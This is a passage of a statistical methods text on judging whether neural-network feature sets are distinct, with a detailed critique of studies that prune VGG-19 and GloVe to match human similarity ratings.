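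### Choosing each set twice

Noisy selection also makes sets of units differ. If an analyst chooses units by how well they fit human ratings, a second batch of ratings for the same concept will give a somewhat different set. The analyst can measure this variation by splitting the selection data at random and choosing each set twice, once from each half. Two sets are distinct only if they resemble each other less than each resembles its own second version.

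In one experiment, Bavaresco and colleagues used this design when pruning VGG-19 to fit human similarity ratings. For each image category, they separated the pairs that people rated as similar from those rated as dissimilar, then randomly split each group in half 100 times.

| Dice coefficient between sets | Animals | Transportation |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves of the similar pairs | 0.69 | 0.61 |
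| Two halves of the dissimilar pairs | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Similar pairs against dissimilar pairs | 0.22 | 0.28 |

For animals, the two kinds of pair clearly select different units. For transportation, the set chosen from dissimilar pairs resembled its counterpart from the other half of the ratings less than it resembled the set chosen from similar pairs, so it was too noisy to support a conclusion. Even the good results may be slightly inflated, because both halves contained ratings of the same 120 images.

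A subspace's overlap with refitted versions of itself can also be far above chance while the subspace is still unreliable. When Sharma and colleagues refitted their subspaces to resampled prompts, the mean overlap was 0.69 in Llama-3-8B, 0.40 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.33 in Mistral-7B. They call the subspaces highly reproducible because random planes overlap by only about 0.0005. But the mean overlap between different categories, averaged over the last 12 layers, was 0.67, 0.27 and 0.33 in the same three models. The resampling figures appear to compare each category with itself. If so, the subspaces of different categories in Llama and Mistral were about as similar as two estimates of the same subspace, and only Gemma showed a clear difference.

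### Correcting for unreliability

When the measure is a correlation between scores, one can estimate what it would be without noise. Suppose each score is the sum of a true part and independent noise, and let its reliability be the true part's share of the variance. Noise increases the variance of each score but not their covariance, so it lowers the correlation. The correction for attenuation reverses this:

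corrected correlation = observed correlation/√(reliability of A × reliability of B).

The correlation between two equally noisy versions of a score estimates its reliability. If the observed correlation is 0.40 and both reliabilities are 0.64, the corrected correlation is 0.40/0.64 = 0.625. The sets are more closely related than they seemed, but noise doesn't explain the whole difference. If both reliabilities were 0.40, the corrected correlation would be 1, and noise alone could explain the difference.

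The correction has several limits. Sets chosen from half of the data are noisier than sets chosen from all of it, so correlations between halves understate the reliability of the full sets. If 0.64 is the correlation between halves and 0.40 is the correlation between sets chosen from all the data, the Spearman–Brown formula with *p* = 2 raises each reliability to about 0.78, and the corrected correlation falls to 0.51. The correction also requires the noise in the two scores to be independent, which is doubtful when the same participants' ratings helped to choose both sets. Because the reliabilities are estimates, the corrected correlation can also exceed 1. For example, it is 1.14 when the observed correlation is 0.40 and both reliabilities are 0.35.

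The formula doesn't apply to Dice coefficients or the adjusted Rand index. For these, the simplest approach is to report similarity within sets alongside similarity between sets. Reliability estimates should also use the same measure as the comparison. In a redundant layer, two halves of the data may yield different copies of the same information, so the Dice coefficient between them can be low even though their scores agree almost perfectly.

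Gauthaman and colleagues compared brain scans using a ratio of this form. They estimated its denominator from each person's repeated viewings of the same images, so that scanner noise wouldn't make people seem less alike. A trained network normally gives the same activations each time it processes an input, so the noise in a comparison of feature sets comes mainly from which units are chosen.

### Separate inputs for choosing and comparing

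Suppose a layer of 4,096 units contains only independent noise, and an analyst picks the 100 units that correlate best with some rating of 120 images. By chance, each chosen unit has a correlation of about 0.2 with the rating on those images. Their average has a correlation of about 0.9, because averaging cancels most of the remaining noise. If the analyst repeated this for an unrelated rating, the two sets of units would look like separate representations of two concepts. On new images, the expected correlation is zero for both sets.

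Comparing the sets on inputs that were not used to choose them rules out this error. Settings should also be chosen on separate data, since picking the best of twenty settings is another form of selection. Sharma and colleagues split their prompts into 60 per cent training, 20 per cent validation and 20 per cent test data. Related inputs, such as frames from one video, should stay in the same split. Gröger and colleagues add that shuffled baselines must also preserve these groups.

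Inputs from a single source can also create or hide a relation. In the five-unit layer, *a* = *s* and *b* = *t* are uncorrelated over the eight images. On photographs where bright objects are always round, *s* equals *t*, and the two units would look like duplicates. The relation *c* = *a* + *b* holds on any image because it comes from how the layer computes its activations. Repeating the comparison on a different kind of input helps show whether a relation comes from the network or the data.

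However, a stable score across data sets is not enough. Nanda and colleagues found that CKA between a random part of a layer and the whole layer was nearly the same on four sets of images, but the accuracy of classifiers trained on that part differed greatly across the four sets.

### Planted structure

A measure that finds no similarity may be unable to detect it. Applying it to data with a known answer can test this. Gröger and colleagues generated unrelated tables and tables with a shared signal, using 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 dimensions. Their calibrated scores indicated a relation in at most 5 per cent of the unrelated cases, as intended, and detected real signals more often as the signals became stronger.

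Synthetic noise is usually more even than real activations, so it is better to plant structure in the layer's own data. Mixing a feature set's units with a random invertible matrix produces a duplicate of the set. Shuffling its rows produces an unrelated set with the same variances. Shuffling the rows of only some of its principal component scores produces a set that partially overlaps with the original.

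Suppose a set has four components with variances of 100, 10, 1 and 0.1. Shuffling the two smallest components across many inputs gives a copy whose CKA with the original is 0.9999, while shuffling the two largest gives a CKA of 0.0001. Both copies share half of their dimensions with the original. Running this test first would show an analyst that CKA does not measure the proportion of shared dimensions.

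Planted structure also exposes errors that reliability checks miss, such as the stable but wrong weights that Helmer and colleagues found with partial least squares correlation (PLSC). Splitting the data in half can't reveal these errors because both halves contain them.

### Reporting every reasonable setting

Most of these analyses involve choices with no single correct answer, such as how many components to keep. Sharma and colleagues show how much one such choice can matter. They varied the number of decision directions they removed before measuring overlap, then correlated the overlap between two categories with the size of the cross-effect.

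| Decision directions removed | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.04 |

The overlaps changed by less than 0.1, but the correlation disappeared in two of the models. Sharma and colleagues used two directions in their main analysis. They argue that the first one or two directions hold nearly all the variance related to the decision, but they also cite the strong correlation as a reason for using two, which makes the correlation less convincing as a finding.

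Selectivity also depended on the number of directions removed per category. In Gemma-2-9B, removing one direction for a category affected that category 1.75 times as much as the others. With three directions, the ratio was only 0.82. Someone reporting only one setting could therefore have concluded that the intervention was fairly selective or not selective at all. Listing the settings in advance and publishing the results for all of them prevents such selective reporting.

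### When agreement between methods is extra evidence

Suppose four methods each wrongly indicate separate subspaces in 10 per cent of cases. All four are wrong together in one case in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but in one case in ten if the same cause produces every error. With a shared cause, using all four methods gives no more protection against this error than using one.

Principal component analysis (PCA), PLSC, k-means and comparisons of distances are much closer to the second situation. If all four use the same scaling of the units, their results on the relation between two feature sets depend only on *K* = *XX*ᵀ and *L* = *YY*ᵀ, the tables of dot products that CKA compares.

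- PCA scores are the eigenvectors of *K* or *L*, scaled by the square roots of the eigenvalues.
- The squared singular values in PLSC are the eigenvalues of *KL*, divided by the squared number of inputs.
- The squared distance between inputs *i* and *j* is *K*ᵢᵢ + *K*ⱼⱼ − 2*K*ᵢⱼ.
- K-means needs only these distances.

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) likewise describes CKA and representational similarity analysis (RSA) as two ways of comparing *K* with *L*. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) treats CKA as a measure of the angle between the tables, and notes that a centred form of RSA is equivalent to CKA. CKA is also closely related to PLSC, because the numerator of the CKA formula in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) is proportional to the sum of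 PLSC's squared singular values.

K-means produces groups instead of directions, but Ding and He proved in *K-means Clustering via Principal Component Analysis* (2004) that it is closely connected to PCA. With two clusters, k-means in effect gives each input one of two values, depending on its cluster. If the values could vary freely, the best solution would be the inputs' scores on the first principal component. With more clusters, the relaxed solution uses more components. K-means can still give different results from PCA because it has to put every input in a definite group, but both tend to follow the directions of greatest variance.

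Methods that use the same tables can still disagree. Both CKA and the share of nearest neighbours that two sets have in common are computed from *K* and *L*, but in the study by Gröger and colleagues, calibration weakened the trend in CKA and left the trend in shared neighbours intact. Methods are likely to agree when they also give most weight to the same high-variance directions. For example, k-means and CKA both treat the earlier pair of sets, which share one dominant unit and differ in 20 weaker ones, as near-duplicates. The sets' first components are also perfectly correlated, and a single PLSC pair holds all of their squared covariance, so all four methods would be misleading in the same way.

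Gröger and colleagues found this kind of shared error in real models. Before calibration, better language models appeared more similar to image models under CKA, SVCCA, Procrustes distance and a related coefficient. The trend disappeared under all four after calibration, so their agreement had mostly reflected a shared bias. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) replaced one correlation with another in an RSA of brain activity, and the results across brain regions had a correlation of 0.99 with the originals. Switching to CKA gave 0.91. This shows that the result doesn't depend on the exact formula, but it adds little independent confirmation.

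An analyst can measure the dependence between methods by applying all of them to many random pairs of sets from the same layer. If two methods rank the pairs in nearly the same order, they should count as one method.

Interventions also depend on what later layers do with the activations, so they can fail separately from variance-based analyses. This is why overlap between refusal subspaces was a poor guide to the size of the cross-effects. The errors specific to interventions, such as activating a dormant pathway, have little to do with variance. But an intervention is not a fully independent check if the analyst used PCA to choose the subspace, since a bad choice would affect both results.

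### An order for the tests

It makes sense to begin with checks that are cheap or could make the later ones pointless.

1. State which sense of "distinct" the claim concerns, list the settings to try, and set aside inputs for the comparison. Once the results are known, they can influence all three choices.
2. Count the shared units and compare the number with *mn*/*d*. This needs no activations.
3. Choose each set twice from separate halves of the selection data. If the two versions of one set differ as much as the two sets do, the next step is to collect more data.
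4. Test the measures on planted structure with the same numbers of inputs and units, and drop any that can't recover it.
5. On the inputs set aside, compare the sets with shuffled inputs and with random sets of equal size, both with and without the shared units. Use at least one measure that gives more weight to high-variance directions and one that doesn't.
6. Repeat the comparison on a different kind of input and with every setting on the list.
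7. Change each set's activations and look for a double dissociation, using random sets of equal size as controls.

Interventions come last because they take the most work and are hard to interpret if the sets are unreliable. The first six steps are enough for a claim about recorded information, but a claim about separate effects on the output also requires the seventh, regardless of the earlier results.

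## A study that combined four methods on an image network

In December 2025, Bavaresco and colleagues published a study that applied four of these methods to the same feature sets. They asked whether different units in an image network best match people's ideas of different categories, such as animals, fruits and furniture, and whether those units pick out different subspaces. They concluded that both the units and the subspaces differ, except that the units for fruits and vegetables select similar information. Their tables contain enough numbers to check much of this.

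### From reweighting to pruning

The study uses images and ratings that Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017) collected for *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*. They chose six sets of 120 photographs: animals, fruits, vegetables, furniture, means of transportation, and a mixed set called "various". Participants rated the similarity of every pair of images within a set on a scale from 0 to 10. Each set has 7,140 pairs with ten ratings each, so the six sets have 428,400 ratings.

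Peterson and colleagues predicted the ratings by multiplying two images' activations unit by unit and adding up the products. They then improved the predictions by reweighting, which gives each unit's product its own weight. For animals, this raised the share of variance in the ratings explained by the image network VGG from 58 to 84 per cent on held-out pairs, or to 74 per cent when the images in those pairs were also new.

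Weights learned on one category did worse on every other category than no weights, which suggests that different categories depend on different units. But weights learned on five categories explained 53 to 63 per cent of the variance in the sixth, which suggests that the categories have a lot in common. The second result may be inflated, because weights learned on the other five categories explained 63 per cent of the variance for fruits, while weights learned on fruits themselves explained only 53 per cent.

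In *Improved prediction of behavioral and neural similarity spaces using pruned DNNs*, Tarigopula, Fairhall and colleagues instead proposed supervised pruning, which deletes some units and leaves the activations of the others unchanged. They argue that the network already represents the relevant features at the right strength, and that irrelevant units only dilute them.

### The pruning algorithm

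Bavaresco and colleagues applied this algorithm to the penultimate layer of VGG-19, which has 4,096 units. Their appendix names VGG-16 instead, but its penultimate layer has the same width. The algorithm has five steps for each category.

1. For each pair of images, calculate the correlation between their activations over all 4,096 units.
2. Correlate these 7,140 values with the human ratings and square the result. This is the baseline fit, R².
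3. Remove one unit, recalculate R², and put the unit back. The drop in R² is the unit's importance score. Repeat for every unit.
4. Start from an empty set and add the units one at a time, most important first, recording R² after each addition.
5. Keep the set that gave the highest R².

The third step tests each unit with the rest of the layer intact, so it can't detect when two units are near-copies and only one is needed. In a redundant layer, very different sets may fit the ratings about equally well. Tarigopula and colleagues tried three other selection procedures, and one of them predicted the animal ratings about as well with 400 units as this algorithm did with 800. The size and contents of a set therefore depend partly on the procedure, and a unit's absence from a set doesn't show that it is irrelevant to the category.

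### How much pruning improved the fit

The first three columns come from Bavaresco and colleagues, who pruned using all the ratings. The last two come from Tarigopula and colleagues, who chose units using 96 images, tested them on the other 24, and averaged the results over five such splits.

| Category | Units kept | R², all units | R², kept units | Held-out R², all units | Held-out R², kept units |
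|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 869 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Transportation | 743 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Fruits | 626 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Furniture | 703 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Various | 928 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Vegetables | 543 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

Pruning improved the fit in every category in both studies, but the two sets of figures are inconsistent. Fit on the ratings used for selection should be higher than fit on held-out images, yet it is lower in every row. Even the baselines differ, although they involve no selection and use the same images and ratings.

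The difference may arise because the R² values in the 2025 table were squared a second time. The square roots of its baselines are 0.58, 0.54, 0.28, 0.26, 0.44 and 0.32, each within 0.05 of the earlier figure. If so, R² for animals actually improved from 0.58 to 0.77, a proportionally smaller gain than the table suggests. The chosen units would be the same, because squaring doesn't change which set fits best.

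Bavaresco and colleagues didn't repeat the held-out test because the earlier study had already done it for these images. That earlier test is reasonable evidence that pruning finds something real, but fit on the selection data can still exaggerate how much. Bao and Hasson (2024), in *Identifying and interpreting non-aligned human conceptual representations using language modeling*, report fit on both selection and held-out data. They pruned GloVe, which represents each word as 300 numbers learned from text, to match people's similarity ratings of verbs.

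For verbs of touch, as rated by sighted people, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.69 on the ratings used for selection but only to 0.38 on held-out verbs. For verbs such as "buzz" and "beep", it rose from 0.16 to 0.64 on the selection data but fell from 0.13 to 0.06 on held-out verbs. Overfitting was easier in these categories because each had only about 105 pairs of verbs.

### The number of shared units

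Bavaresco and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets with the Dice coefficient. Since random sets of *m* and *n* units from a layer of *d* units share *mn*/*d* units on average, the expected coefficient is

2*mn* / (*d*(*m* + *n*)).

The table compares the published coefficients with the values this formula gives for the set sizes above. The last column shows the correlation between the two sets' scores on their first principal components.

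| Pair | Dice | Expected by chance | First-component correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruits and vegetables | 0.28 | 0.142 | 0.90 |
| Animals and fruits | 0.20 | 0.178 | 0.69 |
| Transportation and furniture | 0.19 | 0.176 | −0.30 |
| Furniture and vegetables | 0.15 | 0.150 | −0.44 |
| Animals and vegetables | 0.16 | 0.163 | 0.63 |
| Transportation and vegetables | 0.15 | 0.153 | 0.18 |
| Animals and transportation | 0.19 | 0.196 | 0.46 |
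| Fruits and furniture | 0.14 | 0.162 | −0.51 |
| Animals and furniture | 0.15 | 0.190 | −0.62 |
| Transportation and fruits | 0.13 | 0.166 | 0.14 |

Bavaresco and colleagues put the chance level between 0.04 and 0.1 and conclude that all the sets overlap more than random sets would. But the set sizes in their table imply a chance level between 0.14 and 0.20. For random sets of these sizes, the coefficient has a standard deviation of about 0.013, so seven of the ten pairs are within two standard deviations of chance. The overlap between fruits and vegetables is about ten standard deviations above chance.

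The overlap between animals and furniture is about three standard deviations below chance, as is the overlap between transportation and fruits. The corrected figures are therefore better evidence than the published comparison that categories use different units, but only for these two pairs. Most other pairs overlap about as much as random sets.

The study also counted how many of five sets each unit belonged to. Bavaresco and colleagues describe these as the five single-category sets, leaving out "various". But those sets have a combined size of 3,484, while the counted memberships add up to 3,669, the total for the sets without transportation. The table compares the count with what random sets would give, using the set sizes that add up to 3,669.

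| Number of sets a unit belongs to | Units in the study | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,563 | 1,519 |
| 1 | 1,622 | 1,675 |
| 2 | 713 | 728 |
| 3 | 172 | 156 |
| 4 | 25 | 16 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.7 |

Bavaresco and colleagues find it striking that only one unit was in all five sets. Because many units were in none of the sets, they infer that those units are irrelevant to human similarity. Choosing units at random would give nearly the same numbers for the five single categories, with an expected 0.5 units in all five sets and about 1,608 in none. The count of shared units is consistent with there being no core set, but random pruning would produce much the same count.

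The earlier word studies have the same problem. In *Enhancing Interpretability using Human Similarity Judgements to Prune Word Embeddings*, Flechas Manrique, Bao and colleagues (2023) pruned GloVe for eight categories, including sports, birds and professions, and kept 20 to 40 per cent of its 300 features for each. No feature was kept in all eight sets, or even in seven. With random sets of the same average sizes, the expected number of features is about 0.02 in all eight sets and 0.4 in seven.

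Bao and Hasson compared verbs of sight with "amodal" verbs such as "learn" and "discover". The Dice coefficient between the two sets of features was 0.42 for sighted people and 0.04 for people blind from birth. Bao and Hasson suggest that amodal verbs have a stronger visual component for sighted people.

But they cut the larger set to the size of the smaller before comparing the two, so the chance level is the smaller set's size divided by 300. The smaller set had 126 features for the sighted group and 25 for the blind group, which gives chance levels of 0.42 and 0.08. The sighted group's result matches chance. Their highest coefficient, 0.89, is more convincing because its chance level is 0.18. It compares the sets for blind and sighted people on verbs of light emission, such as "twinkle".

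Comparing importance scores avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on where each set is cut off. In *Explaining Human Comparisons using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps*, Truong, Pesenti and Hasson (2024) scored the 512 feature maps of VGG-16's last convolutional layer, each of which holds one filter's responses across the image. They used the same six image sets and correlated the scores between categories.

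The correlation between fruits and vegetables was 0.67 for a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 0.48 for one trained on another collection. Most of the other correlations were between −0.2 and 0.2. This supports the main pattern in the unit overlaps, where one pair was clearly related and the rest had little relation.

### Four comparisons on 50,000 other images

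Different units can carry the same information, so Bavaresco and colleagues also compared the information the sets carry. They ran ImageNet's 50,000 validation images through the network and recorded the activations of each set's units, which gave six tables with one row per image. They compared the tables in four ways.

- Principal component analysis (PCA): they correlated the images' scores on each set's first component.
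- Partial least squares correlation (PLSC): they measured shared covariance using 5 to 30 latent pairs.
- Clustering: they grouped the images with k-means, choosing between 2 and 10 clusters by the silhouette coefficient, and compared the groupings using the adjusted Rand index (ARI).
- Activation maximisation: they added up each set's activations and looked at the five images with the highest sums and the five with the lowest.

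All four methods indicate that fruits and vegetables are closely related. Their first components have a correlation of 0.90, PLSC shows consistently strong alignment, and both the groupings and the top images are very similar. The two sets share about 164 units, twice the 83 expected by chance. If all the other units were uncorrelated and varied equally, this overlap would give the two sets' averages a correlation of only 0.28, so most of the similarity must come from different units that follow related patterns.

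The methods appear to give conflicting results for furniture. PLSC values between furniture and every other set are low, even with 30 latent pairs, and the furniture groupings match those of the other sets no better than chance. Bavaresco and colleagues describe furniture's first-component correlations as low and negative, and treat all three results as evidence that the furniture set is distinct.

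The correlation between furniture and animals is −0.62, almost the same size as the 0.63 between animals and vegetables. The sign carries very little information, because the software that Bavaresco and colleagues used makes the score with the largest magnitude positive. A single image out of 50,000 therefore determines the sign. Furniture correlates negatively with the other five sets, and the remaining ten correlations are positive, so reversing the furniture scores would make all fifteen positive.

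The simplest explanation is that furniture shares an axis with the other sets but its scores run in the opposite direction. The images fit this explanation. The animal set responded most to animals, especially birds, and the fruit set to fruits, while both responded least to man-made objects with straight, parallel lines. The furniture set responded most to man-made objects with straight lines and least to animals or dense vegetation. The axis seems to run from natural to man-made things. An image's score on the animal set's first component predicted 38 per cent of the variance in its score on the furniture set's first component.

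An ARI near zero can occur even with such an axis. Suppose two sets rank the images in exactly opposite orders, but each spreads out the images at its high end and bunches the others together. If k-means separates the top 30 per cent from the rest under each set, the two groupings have an ARI of 0.01, even though either ranking determines the other.

PLSC ignores signs, so it should detect the axis. With the same scaling, the covariance between the first pair of latent variables must be at least as large as the covariance between the two first components. The overall score can still be low if the sets' other patterns have little in common. Different scaling could also contribute to a low score, because the PLSC software standardises the units by default and the PCA software doesn't. In either case, the furniture set isn't separate from the animal set in its main direction of variation, although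 it may be separate in others.

Transportation is a better candidate for a distinct dominant pattern. Its first component has correlations of 0.14 with fruits, 0.18 with vegetables, −0.30 with furniture and 0.46 with animals. Its top images were vehicles and other man-made objects, and its lowest were mostly faces and body parts. The correlations could still be low because the sets rank similar components differently, so that transportation's second or third component matches the first component of another set. Correlating several components from each set would test this.

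Transportation is also an example of how little can be learned about content from unit overlaps. "Various" overlaps more with transportation (Dice coefficient 0.25) than with fruits (0.19), but its first-component correlation is lower with transportation (0.13) than with fruits (0.81). Bavaresco and colleagues note this contrast themselves.

### Similar and dissimilar pairs

In a second experiment, Bavaresco and colleagues asked whether people use different dimensions to compare similar things than to compare dissimilar things. For example, people might compare a gorilla with another primate by facial features, but with a zebra by body shape. The experiment used the design from the previous section. The researchers separated similar pairs from dissimilar pairs at the median rating, then randomly divided the ratings for each kind of pair into two parts, repeating the division 100 times.

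The previous section gave the Dice coefficients for animals and transportation. The table gives the averages for the other four categories.

| Sets compared | Fruits | Furniture | Various | Vegetables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two parts of the similar pairs | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Two parts of the dissimilar pairs | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Similar against dissimilar pairs | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.37 |

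Across all six categories, the coefficients were 0.59 to 0.69 between sets from two parts of the similar pairs, and 0.21 to 0.37 between a set from similar pairs and a set from dissimilar pairs. All four parts use the same 120 images, so the images can't explain the difference. This comparison therefore isolates the effect of the ratings better than the one between categories, where both the images and the ratings differ. The sets from dissimilar pairs agreed less with each other, which Bavaresco and colleagues attribute to noisier ratings.

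The significance tests add little to these averages. Bavaresco and colleagues ran 48 t-tests on the coefficients from the 100 divisions and report *p* < 0.001 for nearly all of them. But the 100 divisions all split the same set of ratings, so they aren't independent observations. Using 10,000 divisions would make the *p*-values far smaller without adding information about people. New raters or new images would better test whether the result generalises.

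The psychological conclusion also has a problem. Suppose people judge every pair by the same rule, in which dissimilarity is ten times the difference in type plus the difference in size. Suppose also that there are three types, at 0, 1 and 3 on a scale, and that sizes range from 0 to 1. The dissimilarity between two objects of the same type is then at most 1 and depends only on size, while between objects of different types it is at least 10 and varies mostly with type.

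If the median falls between these two groups, pruning on the similar pairs will favour units that follow size, and pruning on the dissimilar pairs will favour units that follow type. The units would differ even though the rule never changed. The experiment therefore shows that pruning on the two kinds of pair selects different units, but not that people switch dimensions.

Bavaresco and colleagues also checked whether the difference extends beyond the choice of units. They passed new images through the pruned networks and compared the tables of distances between images. They used 398 animal images, one for each of ImageNet's animal classes, and 56 to 58 images each of fruits, furniture and vegetables. In all four categories, the tables matched best between the two networks pruned on similar pairs and between the two pruned on dissimilar pairs. The animal result held when they replaced each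 image with another from the same class.

Four networks give six comparisons, so the probability that two particular comparisons rank highest is 1/15 if every order is equally likely. Bavaresco and colleagues use this figure to argue that the result in all four categories is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the six comparisons aren't independent, because each network appears in three of them, so some orders may be more likely than others. The probability could then be as high as 1/3, the chance of pairing the four networks correctly. Even so, the probability of the same result in four independent categories would be at most 1/81, so the dependence weakens the argument but doesn't refute it.

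This is the study's best evidence that different sets record different information. It uses new images and compares each set with a second version of itself. However, distance tables, like the other variance-based measures, mostly reflect the strongest patterns.

### What the pruned networks can still do

Results from Tarigopula and colleagues show that the sets also share a good deal of information. They passed only the kept units' activations to VGG-19's final layer and measured how often it identified the correct class out of 1,000. The full network was correct 74.5 per cent of the time. The pruned networks, with roughly 560 to 830 units each, were correct 56 to 66 per cent of the time without retraining. A network pruned on furniture ratings can therefore still recognise most things in the other categories.

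This fits the redundancy that Nanda and colleagues found in VGG16's penultimate layer. It also means the sets are unlikely to have separate column spaces. They probably contain many of the same quantities in different proportions.

Pruning changed the network's mistakes. When the full network badly misclassified an image of something other than an animal, it labelled the image as an animal 5 per cent of the time. For the network pruned on animal ratings, the figure was 30 per cent. This is evidence that the animal set affects the output in a particular way. The result is only half of a double dissociation, because Tarigopula and colleagues didn't report the same analysis for a network pruned on another category.

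Bavaresco and colleagues took 89 generated animal pictures that users had preferred and 89 that users had rejected. They measured how far each group was from real photographs with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the means and covariances of activations. In 1,000 rounds, each with 60 images from every group, the preferred images were closer to the real ones than the rejected images were 603 times with the full Inception-V3 network and 650 times with a version pruned on animal ratings.

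They report that the difference is highly significant. But the 1,000 rounds reused the same images, so a test that treats the rounds as independent overstates the evidence, as with the 100 random divisions. The result is a reason to try pruning on more images, and they present it that way.

### Controls the study reports

| Control | In the study |
|---|---|
| Comparing sets on images not used to choose them | yes |
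| Choosing each set twice | in the second experiment only |
| Chance level for shared units | yes, but too low |
| Chance correction for clustering | yes |
| Several settings | for the number of latent pairs in PLSC |
| Random sets of equal size | not reported |
| Removing shared units | not reported |
| Shuffling the images for PLSC | not reported |
| Changing the activations of one set at a time | not reported |

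Bavaresco and colleagues avoided canonical correlation analysis because their sets share units. Repeating PLSC without the shared units would still be useful, especially for fruits and vegetables.

A comparison with random sets of equal size would do most to clarify the results. If pairs of random sets of about 700 units from this layer usually have first-component correlations near 0.9, then fruits and vegetables are no more alike than any two groups of units, and every other pair is unusually distinct. If random pairs usually score about 0.3, the correlation between fruits and vegetables is remarkable, and transportation's low correlations are ordinary. Bao and Hasson used such a control when measuring predictive accuracy on held-out verbs of sight. The chosen features reached a correlation of 0.68 with sighted people's ratings, compared with 0.50 for random sets of the same size.

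The first experiment also lacks a second set of units for each category to compare with the first, but the second experiment suggests how similar the two might be. Sets chosen from two parts of the same ratings usually had a Dice coefficient of about 0.5 to 0.7, far above the 0.13 to 0.28 between sets for different categories. Noise in the ratings is therefore unlikely to explain why the sets differ between categories, although using new photographs of animals might still produce a rather different set.

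### Why the authors prefer pruning, and their caveats

Flechas Manrique and colleagues favor pruning over reweighting partly because it is easier to interpret. They point out that reweighting applies its weights to products of two items' features, which makes the weights hard to read as properties of the features. They add that reweighting assumes every feature matters in every domain and doesn't produce a subset for further study. The last point is the most relevant to identifying subspaces, because feature sets have to be selected before they can be compared.

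Tarigopula and colleagues also argue that pruning predicts better and does less damage. Pruning beat three other methods in 17 of 18 comparisons on held-out images. Reweighting the layer with Peterson and colleagues' method cut the network's classification accuracy from 72.7 to 9.4 per cent. A version of reweighting that allowed only positive weights classified almost as well as pruning, so reweighting doesn't have to do this much damage.

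Pruning's advantage in prediction depends on which results for Peterson and colleagues' method are used. When Tarigopula and colleagues ran that method, it explained 71 per cent of the variance for animals and 27 per cent for vegetables, compared with 75 and 41 per cent for pruning. Peterson and colleagues report 74 per cent for animals and 35 per cent for vegetables on new images. For transportation, they report 58 per cent, above pruning's 55. The two groups divided the images differently, so small gaps between their results mean little.

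Bavaresco and colleagues note that the number of ratings grows with the square of the number of images, which makes the method expensive for large collections. They suggest asking people to pick the odd one out instead, which takes far fewer judgements. They also acknowledge that regression may sometimes predict better than pruning.

Their most important caveat is that one shouldn't expect a kept unit to correspond to a feature of human perception. A unit's activation may be a linear combination of other units' activations, so the same structure can appear in different units. Truong (2026) reports a consistent result in *Modeling Cognition by Pruning and Topography-Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. In a network that processed images of different numbers of items, the units that pruning kept to match human judgements of number often weren't the ones that a standard statistical test identified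 as number detectors. Truong concludes that the match with human judgements comes from the geometry of the whole population of units.

Pruning can also keep units that don't represent what people judged. If animals of similar shape tend to appear against similar backgrounds, units that respond to grass or water will help predict ratings based on shape. The animal set's subspace would then partly represent the backgrounds in the photographs.
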